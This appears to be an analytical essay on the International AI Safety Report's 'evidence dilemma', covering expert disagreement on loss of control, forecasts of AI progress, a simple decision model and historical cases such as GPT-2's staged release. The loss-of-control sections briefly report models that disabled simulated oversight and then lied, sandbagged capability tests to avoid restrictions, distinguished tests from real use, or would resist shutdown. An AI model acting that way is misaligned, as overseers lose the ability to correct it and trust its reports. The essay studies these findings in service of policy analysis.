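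The panel lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. They include the effects of AI on jobs and economic growth, the effectiveness of governance measures, and the misuse of biology and chemistry by people who don't work for a state. On such misuse, the panel writes that studies show AI gradually lowering the expertise required, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Bengio reached a similar conclusion in 2025. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, so state weapons programmes are outside its scope.

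The report also notes that most research on the effects of AI covers rich countries, large firms and people who use English, a limitation that an overall rating could easily hide. Results differ even among rich countries, so evidence that is robust for one country might be nearly useless for another. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

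The panel had much firmer evidence on cybersecurity than Bengio did in 2025. Anthropic's Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox's developers fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, but with the help of advanced models they fixed 423 in April 2026. Other programmers can check a flaw in published code, which makes this stronger evidence than a score on a company's private test. It shows that AI can find flaws, but attackers would still have to exploit them to cause harm.

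The preliminary report also shows why a traceable account is useful. Its executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy gives a figure of roughly 60%, uses 1940 as the baseline, and covers only the United States. The difference is small, but someone who reads only the summary could mistake a finding about one country for a finding about the world.

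Unlike the summary, the governance chapter mentions that policymakers who act early would decide "with insufficient scientific grounding". It doesn't mention the harm that early action could do. Elsewhere, the panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", after listing problems with measuring AI and some possible responses, including harder tests, methods for looking inside models, and monitoring after release. But it also notes that few organisations have invested enough in the tests and that there is no common standard for analysing how people use AI. The panel's optimism may be justified, but it gives no rating of its members' confidence.

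The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supports the dilemma, but its support is not independent confirmation. The governance chapter of its *Preliminary Report* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the idea, and Bengio co-chairs the panel. At least four other panel members contributed to that report's 2025 edition, including Hoda Heidari, who was one of its writers. In the IPCC's terms, the two reports show agreement, but they amount to much less than two independent lines of evidence.

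## How did the report present disagreement among experts?

A government with thin evidence must rely heavily on expert judgement, so it matters how many experts think a danger is real. UK government rules required the International AI Safety Report to state clearly where experts agree and to acknowledge where and why they disagree. The report usually says that "some" experts hold one view and "others" hold another. It explains fairly well why they disagree, but doesn't say how many are on each side.

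### Loss of control in 2025

In 2025, Bengio described three views of loss of control among experts. Some considered it implausible and some considered it likely. Others thought it had a modest chance of happening but deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. He cited nobody for these views in the passage listing them.

All sides agreed that AI could undermine human control only if it had much stronger capabilities and used them against the people in charge. The 2025 edition lists ten capabilities that might matter, including deception, hacking and self-replication. Researchers didn't know which combination would be enough, but tests of OpenAI's o1 had found rudimentary versions of several of the capabilities.

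Bengio claimed that AI was unlikely to develop these capabilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid. Part of the dispute over loss of control is therefore about the pace of progress, which is easier to observe.

The rest of the dispute is about whether AI would use such capabilities. Someone could instruct it to, and one founding figure of modern machine learning has argued that people shouldn't resist AI succeeding them. Researchers more often worry about misalignment, an AI system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers and users. Bengio says the evidence is mixed on whether misalignment will get easier or harder to prevent. In one study, people with little time gave feedback on an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write summaries that were convincing but increasingly false. But training on human feedback had also greatly reduced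 some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive answers.

Some researchers also rely on mathematical models, which suggest that most goals are harder to achieve when somebody can interfere. For example, an AI system whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop its owner from switching it off. Bengio points out that some key models are wrongly based on the assumption that every possible way an AI could generalise from its training is equally likely. Researchers also can't directly observe a "goal" inside a real AI model.

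This account helps readers see why informed people disagree. It is less helpful to those who consider loss of control implausible, because it presents their case mainly as doubts about other people's evidence.

The three views are also hard to compare because the experts may have been answering different questions. The executive summary refers to the chance of loss of control "within the next several years", while the summary at the start of the section gives no period. An expert who thinks it implausible by 2030 but likely by 2060 could fit into two of the groups. The possible outcomes also vary widely. Some experts took human extinction seriously, but Bengio notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without collapsing the internet.

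### The reasons given in 2026

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues describe two views of loss of control instead of three. Some experts consider it implausible, and others consider it likely enough to deserve attention because of its severity. Experts who simply think it likely are no longer listed separately. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether expert opinion changed or only the wording did.

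The 2026 edition is clearer about why experts disagree. It attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, whether AI will tend to use these abilities harmfully, and where people will deploy it.

Some sceptics argue that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities. Laboratory tests provide some evidence against this view. Models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then produced false statements about what they had done. But models also lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computers for running copies of themselves.

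The evidence on harmful tendencies is harder to interpret. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. Nobody knows whether behaviour like this predicts worse behaviour outside a laboratory.

Deployment received less attention in 2025, when Bengio treated it mainly as something that affects how capable AI would need to be, but it is now a separate factor. An AI system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Some sceptics expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour, but competition could push companies to give AI more access and spend less on safeguards. Governments can influence deployment directly, for example with rules on what AI may access, even while researchers disagree about capabilities.

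Separating these sources of disagreement is useful because people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Suppose two experts both consider loss of control implausible, one because she thinks AI will never be able to carry out long plans, and the other because he trusts companies to keep AI away from power grids. A model that could work unsupervised for months should change her mind, but not necessarily his.

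Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how common each reason is. They cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that it isn't, but the number of citations is a poor measure of how many experts hold each view.

### The pace of progress

The 2025 International AI Safety Report found support in both the evidence and expert opinion for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress. Experts mainly disagreed about whether more computing power and data could overcome AI's limitations. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, and by 2030 it could reach 10,000 times its 2023 level. Supporters of this approach pointed out that it had already solved many problems. Early language models such as GPT-1, for example, could rarely write a coherent paragraph. Critics replied that models still relied partly on memorised answers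 and lacked common sense, so further progress might require new ideas.

This is a fair summary of the dispute, but the three speeds cover almost every outcome, so only a complete halt would have proved the prediction wrong.

Bengio and colleagues were more specific in 2026. They used four OECD scenarios for 2030, each with a comparison from the history of technology.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
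|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can handle longer tasks on a computer but has trouble learning new skills | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many professional tasks that take people a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
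| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental tasks, but is mostly still behind at physical ones | DNA sequencing, which improved at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios are an improvement because someone could check them in 2030. But the edition calls all four plausible and gives no probabilities. A government would plan differently for a 5% chance of a stall than for a 50% chance.

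### The forecasts

The 2026 edition does give probabilities for some narrower questions, drawn from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. In one study, experts saw a 50% chance that AI would score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems written to challenge AI. The study's median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

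METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes another study, of whether AI would speed up AI research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran it with the institute and surveyed 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting other events. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines extra computing power with better ways of using it. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

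Bengio and colleagues report both figures but not how few people they came from. They add that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. They leave out the most interesting result, that most of the disagreement disappeared when both groups imagined the same piece of evidence. According to METR, the superforecasters went from 8% to 18%, while the experts barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. This result is useful to a policymaker because it identifies evidence to watch for.

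The two groups disagreed about what would happen to society. METR asked about four extreme events, including unprecedented changes in world energy use and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median estimates were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even under the assumption that AI progress became ten times faster. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such outcomes. The 2026 edition's description of the study leaves out this result, although it is the part of the study most closely related to the dispute over loss of control.

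### What had happened by late 2026

AI advanced faster in 2026 than the median expert expected. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath and 88% on the hardest, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 75%.

The comparison isn't exact, because the research group Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the test's problems and removed 12. Digital Applied (2026) explained on its company blog that all scores rose, probably because the old version had marked some correct answers as wrong. Still, AI was becoming more common in mathematicians' own work. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026, and 25% did in August. In September, Epoch AI announced a benchmark of 68 problems that had still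 been open in August.

Progress on software was fast too. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete software tasks that take people 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate, and that the length of task it could complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would have needed about 18 months to reach three hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in a result that METR published on 8 May, about five months after the edition's cutoff for evidence, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Experts surveyed at the time had a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year, so AI had nearly reached that level with more than seven months left.

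METR had changed some of the tasks in its test, so this comparison is also inexact. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the rate of growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027.

These results make it unlikely that progress stalled after 2025, as in the OECD's most pessimistic scenario, though it could still stall later. They don't show whether progress will continue at a steady rate or accelerate. Bengio's claim about loss of control was conditional on "extremely rapid" progress. Progress has been faster than expected, but he didn't say how fast it must be to count as "extremely rapid", so it's unclear whether his condition has been met.

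Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress, as they did in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The same analysis gives a reason why higher test scores may not end the larger argument. Some people expect human-level AI to take a long time because they think such tests are a poor measure of progress towards it, so a high score gives them little reason to change their minds.

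### How many experts hold each view?

Neither edition gives a probability for loss of control or the number of experts who hold each view, so those who consider it implausible could be half the field or a handful of people.

A larger survey shows what a report could do instead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as commercially available AI that does better than a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

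The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that did happen, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

These figures are much more informative than a statement that experts disagree. A typical expert on the panel thinks AGI will probably arrive this century but is very unsure when. But the median doesn't show how divided the experts are. They might all have answered about 80%, or their answers might have ranged from 5% to 99%, so a report would need to give the spread as well.

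The organisers also chose the panel's members rather than sampling AI researchers at random, so the results describe the panel and not necessarily the field. Not everyone answers every survey, and 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and the eighth. The highlights of the eighth survey cover AGI, software tasks and AI's effects on society, but not loss of control.

### Are such numbers worth publishing?

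Leaving probabilities out is defensible. Nobody can check an estimate for loss of control against past cases, because there are none. Politicians might also quote a rough guess from a government-commissioned report without its caveats. METR calls some of its combined figures "fragile" because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. With only eight experts, one or two could change the median a lot.

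Summaries of expert opinion can also misstate what a number means. In an early question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 339-person panel what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster could expect about a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" while thinking it very unlikely that progress would be that fast. Commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for revising the report after readers pointed out the error.

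This defence is a good reason not to publish a single probability of loss of control, but a weaker one for omitting a head count, which would measure expert opinion rather than the size of the risk. Bengio could have asked the 96 contributors whether they considered loss of control within ten years implausible, unlikely or likely, and printed the totals. The totals wouldn't have represented the whole field, because he and the governments had chosen the contributors, but readers would have known whether "some" meant 3 people or 40. Bengio and colleagues also can't have objected to all fragile numbers, since they printed the estimates of 20% and 8% from a survey of 18 people.

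### Disagreement within the team

The 2025 edition states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 edition similarly states that contributors "differ on some points". Neither statement specifies what they disagreed about.

Under the UK government's rules, panel members could have an objection noted, but writers and senior advisers had no such right, although they shared the credit for the report. Writers also had to present disagreement in "the wider expert community", so a writer's own objection could appear as something "some experts" believe, and nobody had to record whose view it was. Readers therefore can't tell whether the experts who consider loss of control implausible include anyone who worked on the section about it.

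## Is it a true dilemma, and does the argument hold?

Two experts who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree that governments face an evidence dilemma, because the argument doesn't depend on any particular probability. It has five premises:

- Evidence about a risk from AI arrives slowly.
- The harm can arrive quickly.
- Acting early has real costs.
- Acting late may fail.
- No third course avoids both the costs of acting early and the danger of acting late.

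In logic, a dilemma is an argument that offers two options, called horns, and shows that each leads to something bad. A critic can answer it by showing that one of the options isn't so bad, or by finding an option the argument left out, which is called "slipping between the horns".

Bengio says only that each option could turn out badly, not that each must, and his executive summary also calls the problem a "trade-off". He adds that early warning systems may reduce the dilemma, which makes sense for a trade-off but not for a choice with no good option.

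Worded this cautiously, the argument is valid, but its conclusion is modest. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella might carry it for nothing or get wet, but few people would call that a dilemma, because an umbrella weighs very little. Whether governments face a hard choice over AI depends on how likely each bad outcome is and how much harm it would do.

### Do the premises hold?

Evidence arrives slowly for only some AI risks. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, distinguishes between how new a technology is and how new its way of causing harm is. A new kind of engine may still burn fuel and emit gases that scientists already understand, so regulators don't have to wait years to learn what its exhaust does. Data centres' electricity use and losses from voice fraud are similarly familiar harms, even though the technology is new.

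The article classes AI as a whole as a "weakly defined" technology, a loose collection of capabilities whose risks depend on how people use them. Evidence about those risks emerges slowly because people have to start using the technology first.

The speed of the harm varies too. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models underpin products in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault could affect all three sectors at once. Job losses would probably come more slowly. The 2025 edition cites research showing that earlier automation technologies could take decades to spread, and an estimate that businesses could cost-effectively automate only 23% of the visual tasks that computers could take over. Slow adoption gives governments time to collect evidence, although by some measures people have adopted AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet.

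Most people would agree that acting early has drawbacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for making very capable AI safe, argues that engineers can design a safeguard much more easily once they know how a dangerous capability will arise. A safeguard based on thin evidence is therefore more likely to be counterproductive. Early laws can also fail. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, legislators' clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research did little, because scientific advances easily got around them.

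It's harder to say how large the losses from early action are compared with those from delay. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that losses from early action often add up steadily while losses from delay often multiply, so delay can be orders of magnitude worse. Its example of early action is requiring extra safeguards after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This is a fairly light measure, and the claim is less convincing for more burdensome ones. A rule that kept a useful medical system off the market could also cause losses that multiply, because researchers build on one another's discoveries.

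Late action often works. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how industrial democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. It counts this pattern as a success only if nature can tolerate the damage without a sudden collapse. The premise that late action may fail is therefore strongest for sudden or permanent harm, such as an epidemic that someone starts with help from a downloaded model, and weakest for harm that builds up gradually and in public.

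The remaining premise, that there is no third option, is the easiest to dispute. Putting numbers on the two basic options first makes that premise easier to assess.

### A simple model

The model below uses invented numbers and doesn't estimate any real risk. A government can adopt a measure now or wait for a warning. The measure costs c = 1, in any unit. If the risk is real, it would cause harm of H = 50, of which the measure would prevent a share e = 0.4, or 20.

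The risk is real with probability p. If it is real, a timely warning comes with probability w. There are no false alarms, and a measure taken after a timely warning works as well as one taken early.

A government that acts early always pays for the measure. If the risk is real, it also suffers the harm that the measure can't prevent:

cost of acting early = c + p(1 − e)H

A government that waits pays nothing if the risk isn't real. If the risk is real, a warning lets the government adopt the measure in time, but without a warning it suffers the whole harm:

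cost of waiting = p[w(c + (1 − e)H) + (1 − w)H]

Waiting is better when it costs less than acting early. Subtracting p(1 − e)H from both costs and simplifying gives:

p[wc + (1 − w)eH] < c

Dividing by the bracket gives the threshold for p:

p < c / (wc + (1 − w)eH)

If a warning never comes (w = 0), the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, so acting early is better for any risk more likely than that. If a warning comes half the time (w = 0.5), the threshold is 1/10.5, or about 9.5%. If it comes nine times out of ten (w = 0.9), the threshold is 1/2.9, or about 34%.

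For example, if a risk has a 20% chance of being real, a government that expects a 50% chance of a warning should act now, while one that expects a 90% chance should wait. The two governments could be right to make opposite choices even if they agree on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and how well the measure works.

The threshold also rises steeply as warnings become nearly certain. At w = 0.99 it is about 84%, so it isn't enough to know that a warning is "likely".

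The result also depends on the size of the harm and how much of it the measure prevents. If the harm were ten times larger, the threshold at w = 0.9 would fall from about 34% to about 5%, so even a fairly reliable warning system wouldn't justify waiting unless the catastrophe was quite unlikely. But if the measure prevented only 2% of the original harm, it would be worth no more than it cost, and acting early would never cost less than waiting. Someone who thinks the available rules barely work therefore has a reason to wait, even if they are very worried about AI.

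### How likely is a timely warning?

How serious the dilemma is depends heavily on the chance of a timely warning, which neither edition of the International AI Safety Report estimates. A single estimate would not be enough, because the chance differs so much between risks. A warning is close to certain for voice fraud, since victims have already come forward, but the chance could be close to zero for loss of control if AI systems learn to behave well only when someone is watching. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes a warning from testing less likely.

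Whether a warning is timely also depends on the government that receives it. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Six months' warning is enough for a regulator that can already order a company to stop, but not for a government that needs two years to pass a law. So a government could make a timely warning more likely, without any new science, by preparing its powers in advance.

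A lack of warnings is reassuring only if a real risk would probably have produced a warning. Suppose a risk has a 20% chance of being real, and the period in which a warning could have come passes without one. If real risks produce a warning nine times out of ten, the chance that this one is real falls to about 2%. If they produce a warning half the time, it falls to about 11%, and if they never do, it stays at 20%.

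*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies on a judgement of this kind. It rejects waiting for conclusive evidence about severe harms, but defers work on some risks until more evidence is available. It defers them because it expects researchers to foresee them before any harm occurs, as long as safety research speeds up in parallel. In effect, it assumes a high chance of timely warning. That assumption is reasonable for risks that need several visible advances first, but it would fail if AI capabilities outran safety research.

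### Harms and laws that are hard to undo

The model leaves out the possibility that some mistakes are hard to reverse. Economists have studied this problem since 1974, when two papers showed why permanent decisions deserve extra caution.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody knows how much people will value it later. Development is permanent, but an owner who waits can still develop the land next year. If better information will arrive in the meantime, waiting has an extra value, which they called "quasi-option value".

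An example with invented numbers shows where this value comes from. Developing the land is worth 10. Preserving it will turn out to be worth either 18 or nothing, with equal chances, and the owner will know which in a year. The average value of preservation is 9, so an owner who looks only at averages develops the land and gets 10. An owner who waits keeps the wilderness if it is worth 18 and develops it if it isn't, which gives an average of 14 (ignoring a year's lost income).

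Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner does not dislike risk.

This argument favours whichever option is easier to reverse. That can support strict AI rules, because a company that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them next year, but can't take them back once they are published. However, rules can also be hard to reverse. In a chapter on quasi-option value, the OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, for example when it requires equipment that has only one use. Laws can also last because people come to depend on them. For example, a company that has paid for an expensive licence may want the government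 to keep requiring one from its competitors.

The model can include both kinds of irreversibility. In one case, an unnecessary law stays in force and ends up costing 3 instead of 1. In the other, part of the harm is already permanent when a warning arrives, so a late measure prevents only half as much harm as an early one. The table gives the probability below which waiting is better in each case.

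| Chance of a timely warning | Original model | Unnecessary law costs 3 | Late measure works half as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | About 14% | 5% |
| 0.5 | About 9.5% | 24% | About 6.5% |
| 0.9 | About 34% | About 61% | About 8% |

The case for waiting is stronger when laws are hard to repeal and weaker when the harm would be permanent. In the bottom row, the threshold falls from about 34% to about 8% if a late measure works half as well, because a reliable warning is worth much less when a government can do little in response.

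Option value has limits as a guide to AI policy. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. A lot of evidence about AI depends on models being released, as when users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1. Keeping a model off the market preserves a government's options, but it can delay the evidence the government is waiting for. A limited release to outside testers would provide some of this evidence, though probably not all of it. Later economists also found that Arrow and Fisher's result holds less widely when the decision is about how much to do, rather than whether to do it.

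A similar theory grew up around business investment, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the two theories are related. Companies often do better to delay a permanent investment even when it looks profitable. But *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that delay keeps a real option open only if the company has a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose and a meaningful decision still to make. A government that waits to see how AI affects jobs probably meets these conditions, but one that waits to see whether AI can help someone start a pandemic may not, because its potential losses have no obvious limit.

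### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The evidence dilemma resembles an idea from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

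*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict problems such as air pollution and lead in petrol. Decades later the problems were obvious, but the car had become difficult to change because so many other technologies depended on it, a process Collingridge called entrenchment.

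In both dilemmas, people know too little early on and find it hard to act later, but the later difficulty is explained differently. Collingridge argued that a technology becomes hard to control because society gradually comes to depend on it, which could happen even if the technology stopped improving. In 2025, Bengio emphasised sudden leaps in capability. Collingridge's explanation fits schools and offices that slowly reorganise their work around AI, while Bengio's fits a new model that unexpectedly turns out to be good at designing weapons.

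The 2026 edition also differs from Collingridge in warning about entrenched rules rather than entrenched technologies. A government could end up with both.

Another difference is that Collingridge proposed a remedy, while the International AI Safety Report recommends no policies. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies his dilemma to AI, points out that he never claimed it was insurmountable. He advised people to make "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling list related advice from his work, such as keeping several technical options open. When the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they turn out badly.

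Croy objects that corrigibility costs money. To decide how much to spend on it, a government has to predict how frequent and how severe its mistakes will be, and Collingridge thought such predictions were impossible for a new technology. The objection also applies to warnings about AI. A government can't monitor everything, so it has to choose which dangers to look for, and it can't choose sensibly without some idea of what they are.

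Croy argues that this is a false dilemma because most technologies are neither completely unpredictable nor already beyond control. People can predict their effects to some degree. He suggests pursuing a variety of approaches while knowledge is scarce, including some that are easy to correct, and narrowing them as predictions improve. *Social Control of Technological Risks* supports this middle position with historical evidence. It concludes that experience refutes the extreme claim that effective control is impossible, but that the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread.

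Partial knowledge is a weaker answer to the evidence dilemma than to Collingridge's. It shows that control isn't hopeless, which is enough to defeat the extreme version of Collingridge's argument. But Bengio never claimed that control was hopeless, and a government with partial knowledge can still act too early or too late.

### The precautionary principle

The evidence dilemma is also easy to confuse with the precautionary principle, which Bengio's interim report cited, because both concern decisions made without scientific certainty. But under the principle, governments should not wait for that certainty, while the dilemma only describes a problem. The dilemma also includes the risk of acting too early, which the principle does not guard against.

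The mild form of the principle fits the model well. A government shouldn't ignore a danger just because it is uncertain, and when the possible harm is very large, acting early can be better than waiting even if the danger is improbable. A stricter form would require action whenever serious harm is possible. This would set the threshold at zero, no matter how much the measure cost or how likely a warning was.

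The strict form has trouble with measures that could cause serious harm. If a ban on a type of AI might prevent a disaster but might also delay a treatment for cancer, the strict form would count against both imposing the ban and refusing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is more moderate. It accepts precaution for severe harms, and treats the evidence dilemma as a drawback of that approach because some of the resulting safeguards will be mistakes.

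Some statements of the principle single out irreversible harm, but Sunstein (2008) argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that the idea is poorly defined, because time runs in one direction and every loss is in some sense irreversible. For example, Bengio cites estimates that people who lose their jobs involuntarily earn 5% to 30% less for as long as 20 years, even after they find new work. They can't get those years back, but a government could replace some of the income, though it can't compensate people who die in an epidemic. So it is more useful to ask how much of a harm a government could repair, and at what cost, than whether the harm is irreversible.

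### Is it a false choice?

The most obvious objection to the dilemma is that governments have more than two options. They can adopt weak rules or strict ones, and apply them to every developer or only to the largest. Some rules also produce evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that getting all the substantive rules right isn't necessarily the main aim of AI governance for now. They favour "process regulations", which can lay the foundation for better-informed decisions later. For instance, a government could act early in order to learn, by requiring developers to report the results of their safety tests.

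*Pilot Early, Commit Late* makes a similar point about companies. A company can run a small pilot instead of adopting an AI system fully or waiting. Like waiting, a pilot lets the company decide later whether to adopt the system. The pilot costs something, but the company learns how to use AI in its own work, while waiting teaches it nothing about its own organisation.

The objection is right that there are more than two options, but a middle option doesn't by itself resolve the dilemma. Suppose the government in the model adopts half the measure now, for half the cost and half the benefit, and adds the rest if a warning comes. The expected cost is then halfway between those of acting early and waiting. A half-measure improves on this only if the first steps are unusually low-cost or effective, as they often are in practice, or if they produce evidence.

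A rule that makes timely evidence more likely can be better than either acting early or waiting without it. Suppose a risk has a 10% chance of being real and a 50% chance of a timely warning. Acting early costs 4.00 on average and waiting costs 4.05, so the two are almost equal. If a reporting rule costs 0.2 and raises the chance of a timely warning to 90%, the average cost of waiting falls to 3.49, including the cost of the rule.

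The reporting rule still leaves a trade-off. A government that knew whether the risk was real would lose 3.10 on average. Not knowing adds 0.90 to that loss if the government acts early and 0.39 if it adopts the rule and waits, so the rule removes more than half of the added loss. If the risk isn't real, the government has paid for reports it didn't need, and if the risk is real, there is still a one in ten chance that no warning comes.

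Policymakers also have to rely on limited evidence when choosing rules that would produce more of it. Several jurisdictions have introduced transparency and incident-reporting frameworks for AI, but Bengio and colleagues write that these are too recent for anyone to be certain how useful they are in practice. If-then commitments, which apply a stated safeguard once a stated sign of danger appears, also have to be designed on limited evidence, because they depend on choosing a sign that appears in time.

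A few measures come closer to avoiding the dilemma. Better security for hospital computers protects patients from ordinary hackers, so it would be worth paying for even if AI never made hacking worse, whereas a ban might turn out to have been unnecessary. But such measures only cover risks that resemble problems people already have. Better hospital security would do little about an AI system that its developers can no longer switch off, and a government would still have to decide how much to spend on that danger before knowing whether it was real.

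## When did evidence come too late, and when was early alarm unneeded?

Nobody can calculate the chance of a timely warning for a catastrophe that has never happened, but AI has already produced several smaller cases where people can ask in hindsight whether the evidence came too late or the alarm too early. The answer often depends on which harm they consider and when they ask.

### Cheating with chatbots

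The 2025 report gives academic cheating as its example of a risk that emerged in a leap. Bengio writes in the executive summary that cheating with general-purpose AI went from "negligible to widespread within a year". He cites no source there, and the longer discussion of the dilemma later in the report omits the example.

The "negligible" part is easy to accept, because few students had a program that could write a passable essay before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Good evidence also suggests that the practice is now widespread. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026) reports that nearly 60% of American teenagers in a Pew Research survey said students at their school used chatbots to cheat "very often" or "somewhat often", though they were describing other people's behaviour and may have overestimated it. In Britain, *New HEPI and Kortext Report*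 (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates used generative AI to support assessed work. Such use is not necessarily cheating, since a student who asks a chatbot to explain a difficult idea may be breaking no rule.

Both surveys came out more than three years after ChatGPT, so they can't show that cheating became widespread within one year. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) covers the earlier period. It compared anonymous surveys from three American high schools before and after ChatGPT's release, and the amount of cheating that students admitted to stayed relatively stable.

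These findings can all be true if students who would once have copied from a friend or a website switched to a chatbot. AI cheating would then have spread quickly while total cheating hardly changed. But three schools are a small sample, and some students may not have counted using a chatbot as cheating. Bengio's claim is therefore plausible about how quickly AI cheating spread, but it has much less support about how much harm AI cheating added.

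The research was slow. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of 4,354 students at six American schools, carried out a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The study was published in a journal almost two years later, in February 2026. Schools had to choose their rules long before then, and many of the British undergraduates still felt in 2026 that their institutions weren't keeping up with guidance, tools and support.

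Because of the delay, some students probably learned less and others probably got unfair grades, though it's hard to say how much. The example supports the premise that evidence can arrive after the harm. It gives little support to the premise that acting late may fail, because a university that reacts late can still replace a take-home essay with a supervised exam the following term.

### GPT-2

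OpenAI had worried about AI-written text well before ChatGPT. In February 2019 it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, partly because people might use it to produce misinformation. It then published larger and larger versions over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this "staged release" left time to study the risks and benefits of one size before publishing the next.

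Howard (2019) wrote at the time, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, that academic researchers in the field mostly reacted badly. Some claimed that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was looking for publicity.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, along with what it had learned while waiting. When Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest version 6.72, so publishing the full model seemed to add little risk. Another group showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but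 acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

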